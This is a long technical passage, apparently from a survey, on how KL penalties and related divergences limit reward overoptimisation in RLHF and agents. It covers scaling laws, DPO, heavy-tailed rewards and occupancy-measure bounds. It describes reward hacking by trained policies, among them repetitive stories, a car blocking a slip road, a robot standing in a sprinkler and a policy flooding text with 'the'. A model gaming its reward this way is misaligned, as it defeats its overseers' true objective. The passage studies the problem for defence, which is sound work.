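Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given distance, a policy trained under a strong penalty had about the same gold reward as an unpenalised one. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, an effect they describe as akin to early stopping.

At a given distance, the penalty raised the *proxy* reward but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two. The formula for the best policy gives a reason to expect the higher proxy reward, since the penalised optimum has the highest proxy reward possible at its distance.

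A developer with a gold score can therefore do a single unpenalised run with regular checkpoints and get the same choice of policies as from a series of runs at different β, using much less compute. The penalty is still convenient, because another thousand steps won't spoil a run that has settled near a good distance.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. They also noticed that the limit proximal policy optimisation puts on each update slows the policy's drift from the reference. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty did, but they could not explain why.

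Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite this finding for the view that the penalty slows training and may not improve performance. However, their own results suggest that how developers apply the penalty can matter. When they periodically reset the reference policy, results on the Reddit summaries improved and the reward model was more accurate on the policy's outputs. They think resets lead training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the weights change the reward only slightly.

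### Methods that train no separate reward model

The formula for the best policy π can also be solved for the reward, which equals β log(π/ρ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so direct preference optimisation (DPO) can replace the reward model's score with β log(π/ρ) and train the policy directly on human comparisons. DPO uses no separate reward model, and in its original form the policy generates no text during training, so it is not obvious what the policy could hack.

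Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found that the trusted score rose and then fell as the distance grew. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. The trusted score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset, over 256 held-out posts. With weak penalties, most models did best after seeing a quarter of the data and then got worse.

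The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. A quadratic in d, the square root of that distance, fitted about as well as their curve and has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. So the evidence supports a hump-shaped curve in d more firmly than it supports either formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's training loss is as low as it can be when the policy splits its probability evenly between those two answers, but it is just as low when nearly all the probability goes to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three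 methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

Model size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from the reference at the same β and got worse almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. These results are compatible with Gao and colleagues' because in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, and a larger model is better in both roles.

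They also checked how well the length of a response alone predicted each policy's log-ratios. Length was a better predictor in small models and under small KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget learns the simplest patterns in the data first, and people's preference for longer summaries is a simple pattern. If that is right, a policy trained with a large β can end up learning little except to favor length.

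They also looked for signs of the peak in the training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the policy's log-ratios predicted human choices was much related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both. Without an outside judge, a developer could not have told from these numbers that the summaries were getting worse.

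### How the budget depends on the amount of data

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimisation, and Gao and colleagues found that this generally holds. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxy reward models were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data always helped. But they found no simple formula for the effect of data, so their results can't be used to predict how much further a policy can safely be optimised when the data doubles.

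Part of the answer follows from how the reward varies under the reference policy. Mroueh proves that if the tails of that distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average reward by more than

σ √(2 × KL distance).

A KL distance of 0.5 nats allows a gain of at most one σ, and 8 nats allow at most four. No training algorithm can exceed this limit, but it does not hold for rewards with heavier tails, which the next section covers. The limit applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward, regardless of how much anyone knows about the gold reward.

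Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the missing part. In their model there is a very large stock of possible responses, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, and whoever picked the pairs did not know the rewards or the prompts to come. The reference policy chooses among the possible answers without regard to reward. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, but its average KL distance from the reference must not exceed a budget of K nats. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

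σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The proof has two short parts, one for each term in the minimum.

The first part bounds the gain in mean reward for a KL budget of K. For any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most the KL distance plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the reference mean, for any positive t. Rewards under the reference are normal with variance σ², so the logarithm is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

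The second part concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are possible answers to any one prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so choosing one of those gives only the mean reward on average. At best, the policy always picks the best of the 2pM compared responses, and the best of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log m) on average.

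Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of √2 of this ceiling when the budget and dataset are large. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which gives a complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the ranked responses that fit the prompt and chooses the highest-ranked, much as in best-of-n sampling. Random errors in the labels lower the gain but don't change its form.

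The budget should therefore be about log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while the extra distance allowed by a larger one cannot bring further true gain. The next table shows where the two terms cross for two values of p.

| Comparisons (M) | Budget if p = 1 | Ceiling on gain | Budget if p = 0.01 | Ceiling on gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 nats | 3.8 σ | 2.6 nats | 2.3 σ |
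| 10,000 | 9.9 nats | 4.5 σ | 5.3 nats | 3.3 σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 nats | 5.2 σ | 8.7 nats | 4.2 σ |

Doubling a large dataset justifies raising the KL budget by only about 0.7 nats. The rule depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylised measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. Nobody can measure p for a real task, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one.

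Their model also does not reproduce the fall in true reward after the peak. In the construction that nearly attains the ceiling, the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a proxy is right on average for every policy, so exceeding the budget neither helps nor hurts. Real reward models are not this well calibrated far from their training data, and this miscalibration causes the fall. The rule therefore marks the point where more distance stops helping, but the harm could begin before or after that point.

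### The test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula using Gao and colleagues' method with newer and larger models. The gold reward came from Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The reference policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts people had given chatbots, forming 300 pairs per prompt. The proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

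To evaluate a proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and ran best-of-n for many values of n, up to a KL distance of about 8 nats. They recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached and fitted a straight line to these values against √(log M). They repeated this with the formula for the best penalised policy, applied directly to the pool of responses.

For the smallest proxy with clean labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Across all proxies, methods and label types, √(log M) explained between 95% and 99%, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels.

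This is good evidence that the achievable gain grows very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation with clean labels, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the predicted √(log M). The predicted form was reliably better only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because each is nearly a linear function of the other.

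The test also leaves the budget rule largely unexamined, because the rule concerns the KL distance at which the gold reward peaks, while the fits concern the height of that peak. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold reward, but a developer would want the rule to avoid checking it. They also trained no policies, and a budget in nats that suits best-of-n may not suit reinforcement learning. They name human preferences and actual policy training as the next things to try.

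### What the penalty can do with a gold score

These results make a reasonable case for the penalty. For a given training method, the gold reward follows a smooth curve in the KL distance, with a broad peak whose position hardly changed between two sizes of policy. Anyone who can measure the gold reward at a few distances can therefore choose a good β or stopping point. More preference comparisons justify a larger KL budget, and theory indicates roughly how much larger.

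Mroueh's limit also applies to losses. With the sign of the reward reversed, the same inequality shows that a policy within K nats of the reference cannot *lower* the average true reward by more than σ√(2K), however inaccurate the proxy is. Here σ describes the spread of the true reward under the reference, and the tails must again be light. At 0.5 nats this guarantee is meaningful. At the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for, it permits a loss of 3.5 to 4.5 σ, which would be disastrous in most applications.

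Every part of this case relies on a gold score, from either human labellers or another model. Even putting a number on the guarantee against loss requires measuring σ, which means scoring the reference policy's responses by the true reward or something close to it.

Gold scores can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It chose "A sponge" from ten answers, with a gold score of 0.48, and a sentence about potholes as a structural weakness in roads from 30,000, with a higher gold score of 0.55. They acknowledge that their set-up does not capture the gap between what the labels measure and what people want.

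*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides a more recent case that is harder to dismiss as a single odd answer. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges and a separate 32-billion-parameter model providing the gold score. They tried five values of β from 0.1 down to 0.002, using a version of DPO in which the policy keeps writing new responses. The weakest penalty gave the best result, raising the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 on a scale like the one used for chess players. The usual reading of the plot would favor a penalty at least that weak, since no peak appeared within the range of β tested.

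But the gold model was trained on votes on human-written stories. It matched 79% of held-out votes on such stories, and nobody had checked it against human readers on the policies' stories. In another experiment, at a β of 0.02, 94% of the stories from the policy's best-rated checkpoint began with the same line. This repetition resembles the formulaic summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised policy, except that the trusted score was high for these stories.

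Human labellers can also fail as a trusted score. In the work of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred copied summaries, so a tuning plot based on their ratings would have shown the copying policies as best. When the judge cannot recognise a hack, the trusted score need not fall where the hacking starts, and the plot is then not a reliable guide for choosing β.

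## When rare, extreme reward errors defeat a small distance

Mroueh's limit assumes that very high rewards are extremely rare under the reference policy. Under that assumption, a policy K nats from the reference can gain at most σ√(2K) in average reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that without it, the average reward can be arbitrarily high even when the KL distance is close to zero.

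### Light and heavy tails

The upper tail of a distribution is the part that holds its highest values. It is *heavy* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x, and *light* otherwise. Formally, a tail is heavy if, for every positive number a, e^(ax) times the chance of exceeding x grows without limit as x grows.

The normal and exponential distributions have light tails. If the chance of exceeding x is e^−x, as in an exponential distribution, a draw exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 times and in practice never exceeds 100. A power law has a heavy tail. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², a draw exceeds 10 once in 100 times and exceeds 100 once in 10,000.

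### Raising the score at almost no distance

Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t² under the reference policy. In their proof, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above it, here to 10/t. Each of these responses becomes more likely by the same factor, and every other response becomes slightly less likely. The average score rises by about 20, because the responses above the threshold have an average score of 2t and a total probability of 10/t.

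The main part of the KL divergence is the new probability of these scores, 10/t, times the logarithm of how many times likelier they have become. The table compares this divergence with the one the same move produces when the reward has an exponential tail, where the move adds 10 to the average reward.

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | Old chance under the power law | Cost under the power law (nats) | Cost with an exponential tail (nats) |
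|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1 in a million | 0.082 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million | 0.0105 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 in a trillion | 0.00015 | 10.00 |

With an exponential tail, the logarithm of the rarity grows in proportion to t, which cancels the shrinking probability. Adding 10 to the average then requires a distance of at least 7.6 nats. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required distance falls towards zero as t grows. The same is true for any increase larger than 10, so for any average score and any positive distance, some policy achieves that score within that distance.

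Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of scores to language models. The extension works because the reward depends only on the finished text, and suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over texts. In the formula for the best policy, the total Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists, however large β is. They note that KL penalties on the occupancy measure (how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there) have the same weakness.

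If the true reward has a light tail, a distance near zero keeps its average near the reference policy's. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward stays where it started, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The term means that training achieves nothing, and the result need not be harmful. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) constructs a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true reward, yet maximising the proxy drives the average true reward to minus infinity.

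Such a policy would be hard to recognise from its output. At t = 10,000, it behaves almost exactly like the reference in 999 of 1,000 responses. Someone who read 500 responses would have a 39% chance of seeing an extreme one. At t = 1,000,000, the chance would be 0.5%.

### Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality

Kwa and colleagues also prove a result that favours the penalty. They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the best policy's average true reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

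In the formula for the best policy, the factor exp(proxy reward/β) is the product of exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). When the true reward and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of the true reward, so the policy gets the same average true reward as if it had been trained on the true reward itself with the same β. The error only adds distance, and it doubles the number of nats the policy moves if the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance.

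This matches the random noise that Gao and colleagues described, but not the fall in their gold reward.

### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

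The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's and one outlier. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than a random one.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts with a method that adversaries use to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely unlikely under Llama. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and would gain only about 0.02 in average score. At the same distance, a policy could always choose from the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses. The text falls far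 short of what the theorem needs, which is scores so extreme that a policy can raise its average score a lot while staying close to the reference.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the scores are consistent with light tails. They measured the proxy reward rather than its error, although two heavy-tailed parts would rarely have a light-tailed sum. They also point out that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. 16,000 samples give little evidence about events rarer than one in 16,000. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this last point for best-of-n sampling. However many samples are tested, another reward can give nearly the same results up to that number and still lose all the benefit of selection with more samples.

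Later work mostly agrees about ordinary text. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated tails for 500 prompts and found everything from light to heavy, but this finding has no bearing on the theorem. The paper first rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum.

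### Errors that depend on quality

If the tails are light, something else must explain why true reward falls in experiments like those of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

They give an example to show that errors which merely average zero are not enough. True reward is normally distributed, and only middling responses, with true rewards between −1 and 1, have any error. Under strong selection, nearly all the highest proxy scores belong to middling responses, and the average true reward stops growing. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better of the middling responses need less luck to reach a high score.)

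Unequal errors can also produce a rise followed by a fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider correct and incorrect answers whose scores both follow normal distributions. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse, and its accuracy eventually falls to zero. They estimate that the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

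n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

For a lead of 1 in the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this gives n = 259, or about 4.6 nats. The example has no heavy tail, and the distance is well within the range that developers use.

Dependence between the true reward and the error is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that when the two are jointly normal, the true reward keeps rising under selection as long as it varies more than the error, whatever their correlation. It also gives a dependent, heavy-tailed case in which selection drives the true reward to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, so tail weight alone is a poor guide to how bad the outcome will be.

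Gui and colleagues tested this on real reward models, using tasks with checkable answers. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt with the average for that prompt. The top four were less accurate than average in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on programming problems. One of the six involved Starling-7B, from the family that Kwa and colleagues had examined. The program it scored highest out of 32 was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than one chosen at random, even though best-of-32 sampling has a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the reference.

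They also tested what would have predicted where a smaller n would help, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The spread of the top scores did worse than guessing, at 0.355. The reward model's accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones scored 0.972, and a direct check of the top-scoring responses scored 0.983. Both of these require knowing which answers are correct. A developer who has only the proxy scores can plot their tail, but on this evidence could not tell from the plot whether high scores go to bad responses.

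### Whether training would find these policies

The theorem shows that policies with extreme scores at tiny distances exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find them. They think that with a fixed β, reward and distance are more likely to both grow, in which case true reward might grow too.

One obstacle to this kind of hack is that training must sample a high-scoring response before it can reinforce it. Under the power law in the table, a score above 10,000 turns up once in 100 million responses, so a run of two million samples, like those of Ziegler and colleagues, would have about a 2% chance of containing one. A score above 1,000 would turn up about twice in such a run, and exploiting it would require a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Scores like these would also stand out in the training logs, so a developer who looked at the highest-scoring responses would probably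 catch the hack even if ordinary samples from the policy looked fine. A policy that could identify high-scoring texts without first sampling them would escape this check, but this is a more speculative concern.

Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about a KL budget, or a controller that holds the distance at a target. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks, and how extreme its hacks are. When the distance is fixed and the hacks already score very highly, making them more extreme raises the policy's score more than keeping the ordinary responses good. They expect the true reward to end up near the reference's level.

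They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter model with a controller set to a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward was a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Midway through training, the text was reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the responses filled up with it, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The penalty failed to prevent this, but the hack was easy to find and notice, unlike the rare ones in the theorem.

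### Bounded rewards and a stricter divergence

Bounding the reward removes the problem if the bound is close to ordinary scores. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a policy 0.0105 nats from the reference can gain at most 0.07, whatever the shape of the distribution. A cap of 10,000 on the power-law reward would still allow a gain of 10 for the same 0.0105 nats. The scores of any model with a limited context length are already bounded, because there are only finitely many texts, but the problem remains if those scores can get large enough to behave like a heavy tail.

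Profits, unlike rewards from software tests, have no natural bound. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a trading agent's rewards would leave it with no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Bounding the reward also doesn't prevent ordinary hacks. In the earlier three-response example, the highest score was only 8, and the policy still shifted to the hack once β was low enough.

Another answer is to change the penalty. A limit on the probability ratio of single actions would forbid the move in the table, which makes some responses 100,000 times likelier at t = 10,000. Zhang and colleagues use *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that approaches KL divergence as its order approaches 1 and penalises large ratios more heavily at higher orders. At order 2, the move has a divergence of about 4.6 nats at every threshold in the table. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit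 on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in reward for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws.

To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on proxy scores raised to the power of 6, 8 or 10, with their signs kept. This makes the tail heavier without changing how responses rank, so a test of ranking accuracy would not detect it. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. Because all runs used β = 1 and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, part of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

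In a further experiment, they trained a policy to attack an 8-billion-parameter reward model whose scores they left unaltered. The reward model received token sequences directly, without the prompt, which can produce high scores for nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than under the Rényi penalties, and a second reward model's score rose and then fell. Feeding in raw tokens is unusual, but the result suggests that a reward model with light tails on ordinary text can have heavier tails on the text that an optimiser finds.

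## Whether distance tracks danger

Because the KL formula leaves out an action's consequences, a harmless action and a disastrous one can receive the same penalty. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and can delete either a database or its month-old backup, and the reference policy does each in 1 of 100 runs. Deleting the backup loses nothing as long as the database survives, while deleting the database loses a month of work. A policy that always deletes the backup and one that always deletes the database are both 4.6 nats from the reference.

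A developer who knows that deletion is dangerous can forbid it. Farquhar and colleagues give this as an example of limiting agents to low-risk actions, an approach they note works only where people know which actions are risky. A KL penalty is appealing largely because it needs no list of dangers. But it protects against an unlisted danger only if staying close to the reference policy keeps that danger unlikely, or if dangerous policies tend to be far from the reference policy.

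### What a distance guarantees about a rare event

A small distance does limit how likely any event can become. Let q be the probability of some bad event under the reference policy, and p its probability under the trained policy. For a response that belongs to the event, log(π/ρ) is the sum of log(p/q) and a second log-ratio, which compares how the two policies spread their probability within the event. The same is true of all other responses, with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

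KL(π ‖ ρ) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) + remainder.

The remainder is a weighted average of two KL divergences, one within the event and one outside it, so it is never negative. The first two terms sum to the KL divergence between the event's new and old probabilities, which therefore cannot exceed the total. The table gives the highest p that this bound allows.

| Probability under the reference | Highest at 0.1 nats | Highest at 1 nat | Highest at 10 nats |
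|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

A behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference policy's responses can rise to at most about 9.5% of responses at a KL distance of 1 nat. At 10 nats, the distance that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their sentiment task, it can rise to about 76%. A policy reaches these limits by raising the probability of every response that shows the behaviour by one factor and lowering the probability of every other response by another, so that the whole distance comes from the change in how often the behaviour appears.

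Making an event rarer under the reference policy does surprisingly little to limit how likely it can become under the trained policy. At a KL distance of 1 nat, making the event a million times rarer lowers its maximum probability only from 22% to 5.9%. To guarantee that an event stays below 1% at that distance, its probability under the reference would have to be about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

The bound also covers events outside the text, such as a collision or a lost file, as long as the world responds to a given output the same way whichever policy produced it. But using the bound requires a value for q, the reference's rate of such events, and showing with 95% confidence that this rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without an incident. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot control, warns that staying near a pretrained policy gives no guarantee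 about collisions, force or joint limits without further assumptions about the environment, the controller and which states are safe.

*MMLA* (2026) uses a different bound, under which the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most the square root of half the KL distance. At 1 nat the limit is 0.71, so this bound is far looser for rare events. When applied to each update separately, it allows 100 updates of 0.0002 nats each to move the average from 0 to 1. *MMLA* adds that a limit measured on training runs does not automatically hold for situations that did not occur in them, or for tool calls and side effects.

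### Small changes in actions, large changes in outcomes

The event bound uses the total distance over a run. For an agent that acts over many steps, a penalty can instead use the average distance per step. Like an average per token, this can be small even when one changed choice decides the outcome. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy reward is higher for arriving quickly. A slightly higher chance of a sharp turn towards the cliff barely changes the car's action probabilities, but it can change where the car ends up.

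Suppose a drive takes 1,000 steps and the reference makes the fatal turn with probability 1 in 100,000 per step, so it goes off the cliff in 1% of drives. A policy that makes the turn with probability 1 in 1,000 per step goes off the cliff in 63% of drives. If the two policies otherwise act alike, the distance between them averages only 0.0023 nats per step, or 2.3 nats in total. At that total, the event bound limits the probability of a 1% event to almost exactly the 63% that occurs.

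Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any limit on the average distance from the reference policy, however small, there is an environment in which some policy within the limit loses nearly the whole possible range of true reward. The environment can also be chosen so that every optimal policy is arbitrarily far from the reference policy. Any limit tight enough to exclude the bad policy would then exclude every optimal policy too.

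A limit on the total divergence would rule out the disaster, but harmless changes also count toward it. An agent that differs from the reference by a harmless 0.01 nats at every step accumulates 10 nats in 1,000 steps. The developer must either forbid many harmless changes or set the limit so high that the event bound guarantees little.

Their remedy is to compare the situations that the policies reach. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

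μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × average of Σ γᵗ × [1 if π is in situation s and takes action a at step t, otherwise 0],

where the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes each step count a little less than the one before. The factor 1 − γ makes the values add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards of two policies differ by at most the sum of the absolute differences between their occupancy measures. This holds for every reward function, including a true reward that nobody has written down.

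In a small gridworld, the two kinds of distance rank policies in opposite orders. A robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The policy that goes to the sprinkler is closer to the reference by average KL divergence over actions, but the policy the designers want is closer by occupancy, because it and the reference both spend most of their time watering tomatoes.

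Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergences over responses and over occupancy are equal for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. They are also equal when each token counts as a step, provided the divergence is totaled over steps rather than averaged, because the situation is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools. For example, several commands can leave a computer in the same state, and running a command can have different results.

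Occupancy still does not measure danger. An agent that deletes either the original or the backup spends the rest of the run in situations where that copy is missing. If the reference rarely visits either kind of situation, both deletions take the agent far from the reference. Occupancy will distinguish the two deletions only if the designers describe situations by features that matter, such as how much data the agent can still recover.

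### A lower bound on the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues also ask what a distance guarantees when the proxy is known to be reasonable. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This definition is stricter than one based on whether designers would reject the behaviour, because a policy can cheat in some runs and still earn more true reward on average.

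The definition fits cases where a proxy is good until someone optimises it. In a traffic simulation, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speeds tend to accompany shorter commutes. A policy trained on the proxy stops its car on the slip road permanently, blocking the cars behind it so that those already on the motorway can drive fast.

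Their guarantee uses *χ² (chi-squared) divergence*, which is the average of μπ/μρ − 1 over the situations and actions that the trained policy visits. Making a 1-in-100 choice certain gives a χ² divergence of 99, and doing the same for a 1-in-10,000 choice gives 9,999. Between these cases, KL distance only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, while the square root of χ² grows tenfold.

Measure each policy's gain over the reference in standard deviations of the respective reward under the reference. Then

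true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and define e as the proxy minus r times the true reward. Under the reference, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to another policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation under the reference times √χ². The average of e therefore rises by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). This rise equals the proxy gain minus r times the true gain, and rearranging gives the result.

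The bound also prescribes a penalty and its strength. Training should maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = (standard deviation of the proxy) × √(1 − r²).

For a correlation r of 0.6, this gives λ = 0.8 standard deviations, and for 0.9 it gives 0.44. No comparable derivation exists for β in the usual KL penalty. But the rule requires knowing r, and measuring r requires some access to the true reward. How a developer might estimate r is part of the problem of choosing the penalty's strength without a trusted score.

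The guarantee requires a large gain in proxy reward. At a χ² of 1, no policy can gain more than one standard deviation in proxy reward, by the same inequality. With r = 0.6, a policy must gain more than 0.8 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any true improvement, and even a gain of 1 guarantees only a third of a standard deviation in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy beats the reference on both rewards but the bound cannot rise above zero. Training on the bound can then do no better than stay at the reference, which is safe but brings no improvement.

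The Cauchy–Schwarz step also limits rare events more tightly than KL distance does. An event with a probability of one in a million has a standard deviation of 0.001, so its probability can rise by at most 0.001 × √χ². That is 0.1% at a χ² of 1 and 1% at a χ² of 100. A policy with a χ² of 1 can be up to 0.69 nats from the reference, and at that distance KL alone would allow the event a probability of 6.8%. But χ² does not measure consequences either, since it is 99 whether the policy deletes the backup or the original.

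A penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities cannot guarantee that improving the penalised objective won't lower the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for any penalty that increases with KL, χ² or any of a wide family of other divergences. For every such penalty and every correlation r below 1 between the proxy and true rewards, there is an environment where this failure can occur.

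In their construction, the only choice that matters is whether the agent moves permanently from a situation where the true reward is high and the proxy low to one where the opposite is true. The reference policy moves with probability 1 − γ per step, and the hacking policy moves with twice that probability. With r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, this raises the proxy by 0.083 standard deviations and lowers the true reward by the same amount, at an average distance of 0.0003 nats. The penalty would need a strength of about 250 to cancel the proxy gain. With γ = 0.999 it would need about 2,600, so no fixed strength is enough for every γ. If the penalty used the discounted total instead of the average, a strength of about 2.6 would be enough in both cases. The theorem is therefore a strong objection to penalizing the average distance per step, but a much weaker one to penalizing the total per run.

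### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic simulation, the gridworld and three other settings. In a model of the COVID-19 pandemic, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy gives insulin. The true reward is for health, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. In these two settings and the traffic simulation, the reference policy learned by imitation. The last setting was single-turn RLHF with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward.

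An occupancy divergence can't be computed exactly in environments this large, so the experiments estimate the log-ratio from the output of a second network, trained to tell the policy's situations from the reference policy's. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best strength found for each penalty. For the occupancy penalty, it gives the better of two versions, one with actions included and one with situations only.

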